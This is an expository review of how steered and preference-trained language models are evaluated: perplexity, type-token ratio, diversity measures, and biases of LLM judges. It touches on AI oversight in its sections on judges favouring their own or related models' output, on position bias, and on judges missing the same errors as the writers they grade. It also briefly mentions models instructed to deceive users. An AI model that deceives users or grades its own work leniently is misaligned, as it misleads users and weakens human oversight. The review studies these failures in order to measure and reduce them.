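Researchers who alter a model also use automatic scores to check that it still writes well. One such alteration is *steering*, which changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to each other, while it writes. A common method starts with pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as a cheerful and a gloomy sentence on the same topic. The researcher runs the model on every text, averages the activations at one layer for each group, and subtracts the gloomy average from the cheerful one to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model writes makes the text more cheerful, and subtracting it makes the text gloomier. A small multiple may have no visible effect, while a large one pushes the activations outside their normal range and can ruin the writing. Researchers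 therefore have to show that steered text still reads well, and they usually use perplexity as evidence.

### Sixty topics and a correlation of zero

Macocco and colleagues tested whether perplexity suits this purpose. They used four open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They tried to make these eight models write about 60 topics, such as carrots, socks and golf, in response to unrelated prompts such as "Tell a story". They introduced each topic in five ways: an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the topic, and three kinds of steering. For each combination of model, method and topic, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens.

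The researchers computed perplexity with OLMo2-13B and used a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family as a judge to rate fluency from 0 to 2. To check the judge, they rated about 1,200 of the texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency ratings matched the judge's in 85% of cases and differed by two points on only 15 texts. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

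The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 48 combinations of model and method, counting "no method" as a sixth option. Across these averages, judged fluency had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio. With only 48 averages, they could have missed a weak correlation for perplexity, but not one strong enough to make it useful as a fluency check.

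Perplexity failed at both ends of its scale:

| | Repetitive text | Original text |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", over and over | "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer" |
| Writer | SmolLM3-3B, steered | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned |
| Fluency | very low | high |
| Perplexity of this kind of text | low | high |
| Type-token ratio | 0.30 after two rounds | 0.92 |

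Steering often made a model repeat the topic word, which lowered perplexity, while fine-tuning produced more ornate sentences, which raised it. The low-compute score for topic relevance, the similarity between the text's embedding and the topic word's, can also favor repetition. In one set of examples, "Carrots are carrot" repeated many times scored 0.600, while two sensible sentences about carrots scored 0.542. A study that reported only topic similarity and perplexity would have ranked the repetitive text first on both.

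The type-token ratio did well partly because of how the experiment was designed. The judge's instructions listed repetition as an example of text that deserves a 0, and repetition was the main fault that steering caused. The sampling settings also removed the least likely tokens at each step, so gibberish, which perplexity catches well, was probably rare. Length may have helped too, because the instruction-tuned models were nearly always fluent and tended to write shorter texts, and shorter texts have higher ratios.

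Macocco and colleagues warn that the ratio may not be sensitive enough for future methods that damage fluency in subtler ways than repetition. They also suggest training conditioning methods to maximize the ratio, which seems risky because a list of unrelated words with no repeats has a perfect ratio of 1.

They conclude that perplexity may still suit comparisons between models but is less reliable for judging single texts. However, their correlation of 0 comes from averages for whole models and methods, so it bears more directly on comparisons between models and doesn't show how well perplexity ranks two individual texts. Tan and colleagues found that the relationship across averages can even have the opposite sign from the relationship across individual texts.

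One of the study's main conclusions depends heavily on the fluency measure. In base models, steering that successfully introduced the topic also made the text much less fluent, and prompting and fine-tuning did better on both counts. Perplexity alone would have missed much of this loss of fluency. Two other conclusions don't depend on the fluency measure because they rest on ratings of content. Steering barely worked on instruction-tuned models, and it removed toxic language better than prompting or fine-tuning did.

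### Scorers as strong as the writer

Two studies suggest that a stronger scorer would not have prevented these failures. In both, the scorer was at least as capable as nearly all the writers. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate". GPT-4.1-mini rated the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers computed each answer's perplexity using the same model without steering, so the scorer and the writer had identical weights.

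Strong steering made coherence collapse, sooner and more steeply when it amplified a persona than when it suppressed one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers often use to check for damage, moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas. This stability is not very surprising, because choosing an option doesn't require a model to write a coherent paragraph. Perplexity was little better as a measure of the damage. In Llama it rose markedly when steering amplified a persona, roughly in line with the damage. In Qwen it rose about equally whether steering amplified or suppressed a persona, so it didn't reflect the difference in coherence.

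This may be because average surprisal is the sum of the writer's entropy and its divergence from the scorer, so the score mixes the intended effect of steering with the damage. Successful steering makes the model write things it would not otherwise have written, which raises the divergence even if every sentence is good. Repetition lowers the entropy. If the divergence rises by 0.5 nats per token and the entropy falls by 0.5, perplexity stays the same while the text becomes both more steered and more repetitive.

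GPT-4.1-mini's coherence rating covered clarity and invented facts as well as fluency, so the mismatch is weaker evidence against perplexity as a measure of grammar. It is still just as serious for a study that uses perplexity as its only safety check. Izawa and colleagues also showed that steering just three attention heads, small components of one layer, preserved coherence better than steering the layer's whole output. MMLU scores alone would have shown almost none of the coherence loss that this method reduces.

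*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of editing a model's internal features to make it mention topics such as coffee or yoga. Llama 3.1 8B scored the text. It was stronger than three of the models that wrote the text (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B) and close in ability to the fourth, Llama 3 8B.

Bhalla and colleagues found that the perplexities did not match the coherence ratings, and concluded that the perplexities meant little. They suspected that repetition had lowered some of them. They judged the mismatch from plots, so its size is unclear.

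The coherence ratings also came from Llama 3.1 8B, but here it answered a question about the text instead of supplying probabilities. People rated 100 outputs from each writer, and the model's ratings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 with theirs. The model therefore judged text fairly well when asked about it, even though its probabilities made poor scores. However, it gave the same rating to a readable passage about practising yoga and to one that ended by repeating "initially" over and over.

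The error in these cases came from treating probability as quality, not from using a weak scorer. GPT-2 Large would have rated the repetitive texts too highly, but models at least as capable as the one that wrote them did so too. A more capable scorer can assign just as high a probability to the next word in a repeated passage.

A probability score did work in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B to deceive users or dismiss their feelings, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They measured the average surprisal of each steered answer under the unsteered model, this time instructed to behave well. This score supported the steering settings the researchers had selected with an LLM judge.

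Two features of the experiment made this agreement more likely. The researchers kept only settings with at least 90% of normal coherence, which would have excluded most broken text. They also wanted the steered model to write like the well-behaved one, so resemblance to the scorer was the goal rather than a bias. In a study that steers a model towards a new style, the same resemblance would be evidence against success.

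Even here, the choice of steering method depended on a separate check for repetition. In five-turn conversations about mistakes the model had been told to hide, all three methods kept coherence close to that of the honest model. But the simplest method, which adds the same vector at every token, made the model reuse far more sentences and phrases from earlier turns. Scoring each reply separately can miss this repetition.

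These results weaken some published claims more than others. Zheng and colleagues' report of "minimal degradation" in VISPA rests on a small rise in average perplexity, so that conclusion could change under a measure that penalizes repetition. The finding that prompting preserves coherence better than steering is safer. Bhalla and colleagues reached it using an LLM judge whose ratings agreed with human raters and a rule-based grammar checker. Macocco and colleagues found the same when introducing a topic into base models.

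### Steered summaries

Summaries can be checked for factual accuracy as well as fluency. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty of the summaries, and measured perplexity, distinct-2, ROUGE and BERTScore at steering strengths from −5 to 5, where 0 means no steering.

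As steering grew stronger, the models' summaries first included invented facts that fit the intended tone, then repeated words related to it. A small Llama model's unsteered summary said that the airline Finnair backtracked after criticism over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering, the summary said that people praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. Both summaries use ordinary sentences, so neither perplexity nor distinct-2 would reliably detect the change.

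To validate their metrics, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength. These are the results for steering towards simpler language:

| Steering strength | Judged faithfulness | BERTScore | Judged fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
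| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Every column shows severe damage at a strength of 2 or more, so the main finding, that strong steering ruins summaries, would hold under any of these metrics. But the choice of a safe strength depends on the metric. At strength 1, judged faithfulness is only 1% below its unsteered level, but BERTScore is 10% below. A researcher who tolerated a loss of 5% would accept this strength based on faithfulness and reject it based on BERTScore.

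The early fall in BERTScore probably reflects style. The reference summaries do not use deliberately simple language, so a simplified summary resembles them less even when it is equally accurate. Summaries that stressed the good or bad side of a story also scored slightly lower, probably because the references were neutral, as Braun and colleagues suggest. Treating one reference style as the standard makes successful steering look like a loss of quality.

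Distinct-2 has a milder version of the problem. It was the measure most sensitive to moderate steering, which makes it useful for detecting repetition. But plain language uses fewer different words, so some repetition is normal. At strength 0.5, distinct-2 fell from 0.93 to 0.88 while judged fluency stayed the same or rose slightly.

The researchers left perplexity out of their validation, so the agreement with GPT-5 mini doesn't support perplexity as a measure. When they changed reading difficulty by prompting instead of steering, perplexity was the only fluency measure that didn't stay stable.

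### Does preference training reduce variety?

A model trained on human preferences may write good answers but give nearly the same one every time, so researchers measure diversity before and after training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA 7B in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. One version had only supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. Another was trained further with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to earn high scores from a reward model. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version at a temperature of 1.

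They measured three kinds of variety. For wording, they counted distinct n-grams of one to five words, with a correction for length. For meaning, they subtracted the average Sentence-BERT similarity between summaries from 1. For what they call logical diversity, a third model checked whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted each other, and more contradictions meant a higher score.

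Preference training sharply reduced variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. It also reduced variety among summaries of different posts, but much less. Logical diversity showed no meaningful difference in either case. Selecting the best of 16 ordinary summaries with the same reward model did not reduce variety of wording or meaning across posts, so the reward model alone doesn't explain that loss. Forcing the trained model to stay closer to the original model lowered variety further.

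The logical measure is hard to interpret for summaries. If two summaries of one post contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a higher score can mean more errors. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that preference training preserved useful variety.

The result also did not extend to instruction following, where initial tests found no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their metrics suit short outputs, while answers to instructions are much longer, especially after preference training. Sentence-BERT compresses a whole answer into one embedding, which may hide differences in detail. The paper's claim that preference training reduces diversity "across a variety of measures" therefore holds for wording and meaning in summaries, but not for everything the researchers measured.

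*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) measured the same three kinds of variety for five training methods. PPO and GRPO use a reward score, while DPO, KTO and ORPO train the model directly on examples that people liked or disliked. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles.

| Training | Wording and syntax | Meaning | Logical diversity |
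|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.01 |

All five methods reduced the first two kinds of diversity, which supports Kirk and colleagues' result for summaries. But the ranking of the methods depends on the measure. PPO cut diversity of meaning by 54% and logical diversity by 1%. GRPO caused the second-largest loss of diversity in wording but the second-smallest in meaning, and DPO caused the largest loss of logical diversity. Anyone who claims that one method preserves diversity better than another therefore needs to specify which kind.

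The loss of variety also depended on the rest of the training. When the researchers added supervised fine-tuning on the news domain, all six versions had almost identical scores. When they used pseudolabelling, in which a model produces the training examples, the preference-trained versions varied more in meaning than the supervised version. PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25, while the supervised version scored 0.07.

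The logical diversity measure seems insensitive as well as ambiguous. Variety of meaning was 85% lower in the pseudolabelled version than in the ordinary supervised one, but logical diversity was only 19% lower.

Other studies confirm that variety of wording and variety of meaning can change independently. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) built hybrids that took their early layers from a preference-trained model and their later layers from its base model. As the share of preference-trained layers grew, variety of meaning generally moved from the base model's level towards the trained model's. Variety of wording changed differently, and in many tasks some hybrids had more of it than either parent. A researcher who measured only wording could conclude that such a hybrid was the most diverse of the three, even if its answers varied less in meaning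 than the base model's.

Length can also change the result. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that longer outputs generally varied less in meaning. Fine-tuned models' outputs still varied less than base models' at the same length and entropy per token, so length doesn't explain all of the loss. But the fine-tuned models' longer texts stayed more informative, by a measure that doesn't check facts or readers' preferences.

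The conclusion can reverse when only usable answers are counted. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers to a question, three of them usable, while a preference-trained model gives ten usable answers that express only five different ideas. The base model has more variety overall, ten ideas against five, but less among usable answers, three against five. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) applied this kind of quality threshold and found that preference training increased variety of meaning.

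This doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues, who counted every sample, including the bad ones. They measured how alike a model's outputs are, not how many good alternatives a user can get.

Measures that don't compare passages of text also provide evidence of a loss of diversity. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a study that used models to simulate groups of people. It examined which colours the simulated people associated with words and which concepts they judged to be similar. Individuals varied less when the models had preference training. This result can't be due to an n-gram metric treating a uniform style as uniform ideas.

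Preference training may not cause all of the loss of variety, because most models go through supervised fine-tuning first. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, separated variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs. The supervised and reward-based stages affected these two kinds of variety differently, so a study that measured only one kind could attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

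Most of these comparisons treat more variety as better, or use another model as the baseline. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people instead. It calculates the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, then divides the model's value by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, two people match 50% of the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time and the other 10%, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 1.64.

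On survey questions, three of the four instruction-tuned models tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where a similarity score replaced exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. This made the overly varied models less varied, which a diversity metric without a human baseline would have scored as a loss.

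The ratio measures only the amount of variety. If 90% of people answer yes and 10% answer no, a model that answers no 90% of the time has a perfect ratio of 1. Skobelev and colleagues describe their conclusions as specific to the metric.

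## Does a stronger model acting as judge remove the bias?

An LLM judge is the same kind of network as a scorer, but it answers a question about the text, such as "which notice is more useful to members?", instead of reporting how probable the text is. Researchers who want a number often take it from the probabilities of the verdict. If the judge has to answer "A" or "B",

score for A = p("A") / (p("A") + p("B"))

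If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, text A scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The formula doesn't include the probability of the text itself, so a judge can give "at the disused brewery" a high score even if it would never predict the word "disused".

In the steering study by Bhalla and colleagues, the same model was a fair judge but a poor scorer. A judge's instruction can also specify a particular kind of quality. In the methanol example, a strong scorer gave "intravenous fomepizole" and "appropriate medication" the same perplexity. A judge with the same medical knowledge can rate the first higher if it is told to look for a treatment a doctor could use.

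Judges can also check a text against a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "names the meeting place", which perplexity offers no obvious way to do. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models as rubric judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In one test, each criterion was whether a computer program would pass a particular check, so running the program gave the right answer. Gemma 3 4B was right 46% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 95% and GPT-5 97%.

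Model judges agree with people less often when there is no right answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had open models from 2024 compare answers to general chatbot requests. On 266 pairs where two human annotators had reached the same verdict, the models' combined verdict matched it 57% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42%. Stronger judges would probably do better, but asking a model about the quality of open-ended text doesn't guarantee that it will judge quality well.

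### Judges and low-perplexity answers

A judge that gives a verdict instead of a probability could still favour predictable text, because it was trained to predict text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested for this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 user requests, each with answers from two models and a human verdict. For each of six open models, they computed the perplexity of both answers, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared the model's verdicts with the human ones in each group.

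Four of the six models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a later test. Most judges showed about the same pattern whether or not one of the answers was their own. Because a model's own writing is easy for it to predict, Wataoka and colleagues suggest that *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, is really a preference for familiar text.

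The evidence is a correlation, and length may account for part of it, because longer answers tend to have lower perplexity and judges tend to favour longer answers. The study also couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, which showed the most self-preference, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities.

GPT-4's self-preference may also be smaller than it looks. Its judgments matched people's 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If its answers usually were better, some of the 278 exceptions were probably careless or arbitrary votes, and a fair judge would also disagree with many of those.

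### Is self-preference a preference for familiar text?

If familiarity causes the bias, a judge should also favour answers from closely related models. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own answers.

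To test whether judges favour their own family's answers, Awuni and colleagues compared how each family's answers did with its own judge and with the other three judges. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Checking only whether the Qwen judge scores Qwen's answers above the others would be misleading, because Qwen's answers were the best in the study and every judge tended to favour them.

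Same-family answers were also much easier for the judge to predict. Their mean log-probability per token was −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), against −1.38 (about 4) for answers from other families. With quality, style and length held fixed, belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% (a coefficient of 0.299 in a logistic model). Adding the difference in log-probability to the model reduced that increase to about 12% and lowered the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116.

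This supports the familiarity explanation, but it doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Adding a variable to a logistic model can change the other coefficients for technical reasons, and some answers may be both easier to predict and better. Awuni and colleagues call the result descriptive and say a direct test would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed. They computed log-probability from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

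Pombal and colleagues found less support for it. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own output on a criterion it had failed, and divided this by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They then compared only outputs in the quarter with the lowest perplexity for each judge, where a judge's own text should have much less of an advantage in familiarity. In a separate test, they asked each judge whether it had written the output. These are the combined ratios for nine open models:

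| Task | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own output, recognised | Own output, not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs (LiveCodeBench) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Among the low-perplexity outputs, self-preference remained clear for programs, so familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. It barely remained for medical advice and disappeared for instructions. Recognition separated the cases better, at least for programs. But the low-perplexity group is a quarter of the outputs, so it still covers a range of perplexities, and the judge's own text may be at the low end. A judge may also recognise its own output partly by how predictable it is, so the effects of familiarity and recognition are hard to separate.

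Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Their choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

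After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, models still rated their own selections 0.18 points higher on average. That difference came from two judges that gave nearly every selection the same few ratings. Without those two judges, the difference was 0.003 points. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the ones most familiar to it.

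But every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, so no model had written the sentences it selected, and its selection may not have had lower perplexity, in the usual sense, than the others. If judges prefer predictable wording, self-preference should disappear here, so the result fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation as well as it fits the alternative.

Using a judge from a different family may not be enough, because models also prefer each other's prose. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), five models chose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

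The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. The study shows that they share a preference for machine prose, but it didn't measure perplexity, so it doesn't show that predictability is the reason.

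### Does training give judges a taste for predictable stories?

Preference training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing as a judge, a developer who made a writing model more original might see no improvement in its score. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether it has this effect in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by following two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Each went from a base model through supervised fine-tuning to DPO, and OLMo-2 had a further stage of reinforcement learning.

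Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure how predictable the writing was to an outside reader, the researchers computed the average surprisal of each story under the other family's base model, with the prompt as context. Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. For each judge, they fitted

probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprisal of x − surprisal of y) + c × (difference in log length)

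In this formula, each story's surprisal comes from the base model of the family that wrote it, not from the outside reader. A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when the stories are the same length. The researchers also checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order.

| Version | Change in its stories' surprisal | b, asked which is "better" | Chose intact story, "better" | Chose intact story, "more creative" |
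|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 supervised | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr supervised | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Training clearly changed the models' writing but hardly changed their judging. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the surprisal of Zephyr's stories from 2.105 to 1.581 nats per token, or from a perplexity of about 8.2 to 4.9. For the OLMo-2 judges, the stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats. A difference of that size shifts the base model's choice towards the more predictable story by 2.3 percentage points, and the final model's by 2.8.

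The study used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a larger change. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that training could have added up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The result also concerns only the change during training, and OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories. Wataoka and colleagues compared finished models with people, so a preference acquired before fine-tuning would appear in their results but not as a change in this study.

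The direction of the preference is also uncertain. Each pair compared stories from two different stages of training, and stories from later stages were more predictable. A judge that penalized predictability but rewarded the other qualities of later stories could therefore look neutral. Adjusting for the stage changed the slopes for two of OLMo-2's three trained judges from slightly negative to slightly positive.

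The researchers tried to solve this by using one version of Zephyr to generate pairs of equally good stories, one less predictable than the other. Asking the model for an improbable story had no clear effect on how predictable the stories were. Raising the temperature did make them less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river had vanished centuries ago and then was missing from a map that showed it. Choosing the least predictable of the ordinary stories also turned up some that made no sense. The researchers never ran the judges on these pairs, because a judge that rejected the less predictable stories could have been right.

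In the scrambled-text check, all seven judges passed when asked which story was "better", but every trained judge failed when asked which was "more creative". Most of the trained judges tended to choose whichever text came first. Zephyr's supervised version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". This is the opposite of perplexity's fault, since any competent scorer would assign scrambled words a very low probability.

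The results show that a judge can pass a test with one instruction and fail it with another that differs by a single word. They don't show that a leading commercial model would fail the same check, because these models are small by the standards of 2026 and the stories stopped at 220 tokens, some in mid-sentence.

### Vague and padded answers

A judge can reward blandness even if it doesn't prefer low-perplexity text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied *preference models*, a term that covers both LLM judges and the reward models used in preference training. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, technical jargon or vagueness, and then compared the preference models' choices with human choices on 100 pairs for each feature.

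For a question about the benefits of exercise, one specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague version covers more topics but tells the reader less about each.

The four reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and conflicted with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. They chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. The three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed most from people on length and vagueness. All three were far more capable than GPT-2 Large, so low general capability doesn't explain the result.

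Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims attract less criticism in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. Similarly, "at a later date" is harder to prove wrong than the name of a brewery. A judge that looks for mistakes can prefer the vague notice because it contains nothing to check, even if the judge is told to assess quality.

Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were mostly about research on language processing, so those human verdicts are less independent than the others. The vague answers were broad overviews, not short empty phrases. In the published example, the vague answer is a list under headings and the specific one is prose. The models strongly preferred lists in another part of the study, so format may have affected their verdicts on vagueness too.

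Further training can at least partly correct the preference for vague answers. After training on new pairs in which a good answer beat a vague one, the reward models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with people about 23 points less often. Their average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed almost the same.

### When the writer catches up with the judge

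A strong judge makes up for a weak scorer's lack of knowledge only while it can correctly answer questions the writer gets wrong. Suppose the writer and the judge would each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge would answer about 16 of the writer's 20 failures correctly and can reject the writer's answers to them. If both make the same 20 mistakes, the judge accepts every answer and the writer scores 100%.

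How much two models' mistakes overlap is therefore as important as how many they make. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is 0.71. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only their final choices.

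Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Goel and colleagues found that larger judges were less biased, but still biased. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The adjusted correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which works against this improvement as the models that write and the models that judge both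 get better.

The study used exam answers, so it provides little evidence about style. It also compared many models instead of following one writer as it became better than its judge. But it suggests that in the methanol example, a judge that has learned the same wrong drug as the writer would accept "flumazenil", and one that has never learned about fomepizole could reject the correct answer, as a weak scorer does.

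In the rubric study, GPT-5 judged its own programs more leniently than those by unrelated models. Its programs failed 337 checks, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. For programs by unrelated models, it wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of failed checks. GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy of the twelve judges and also the highest self-preference ratio, 20.

Part of that ratio comes from the quality of GPT-5's programs, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues considered only checks that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. The rest probably arises because a model that misunderstood a problem while writing the program misunderstands it again while judging.

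### What a judge removes, keeps and adds

| Fault | Small scorer such as GPT-2 Large | Strong LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Marks down correct facts it hasn't learned | often | less often, while it knows more than the writer |
| Rewards repeated phrases | yes | usually not, if the instruction covers repetition |
| Treats predictability as quality | by definition | not by definition, but some judges lean that way |
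| Favours text like its own | yes | yes, to a varying degree |
| Rewards vague answers | yes, when they are more predictable | some judges do |
| Misses errors it shares with the writer | yes | yes, and more so as their mistakes converge |
| Changes its verdict with the order of the texts | no | yes |
| Changes its verdict with a label or the wording of the question | no | yes |

The last two faults don't affect perplexity, which scores each text separately and needs no instruction. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. A judge that chose at random would change half of its verdicts, so a higher rate means the judge is partly following position. The Gemma judge changed 79%, as expected if it simply chose the first answer about 88% of the time.

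Running each comparison in both orders cancels this position bias, but it turns every verdict that changes with the order into a tie, which loses whatever the judge had detected about the texts.

Authorship labels affect ratings even when the text is identical. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection of story ingredients was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The first label raised ratings by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. In a second experiment with research proposals, it raised the overall rating by 0.20 points out of 10. Researchers can avoid this effect by removing any sign of who wrote a text.

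Favouritism towards one model is harder to remove. A panel of judges from different model families helps. With a majority vote of five, GPT-5's ratio on programs fell from 20 to 4.2. The choice of judges still matters, because including a model related to one competitor changed 18.5% of outcomes in Awuni and colleagues' study. Voting also can't correct a preference that all the judges share, such as the one for machine-written product descriptions.

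## Is less predictable writing better writing?

Readers have a modest preference for predictable text, though it depends on who is reading. This partly answers critics who object to grading text by perplexity because it favours predictable writing.

### How strongly people prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference *typicality bias*. They explain it with findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and to think better of text that is easy to process. The bias is hard to measure because probable answers are also more often correct, so an apparent preference for typical text could just be a preference for correct answers.

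To separate the two, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. Two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, supplied the average log-probability per token of each answer. They then fitted

log-odds that answer 1 gets the higher helpfulness rating = α × (average log-probability of answer 1 − that of answer 2)

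If typicality made no difference, α would be 0. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07.

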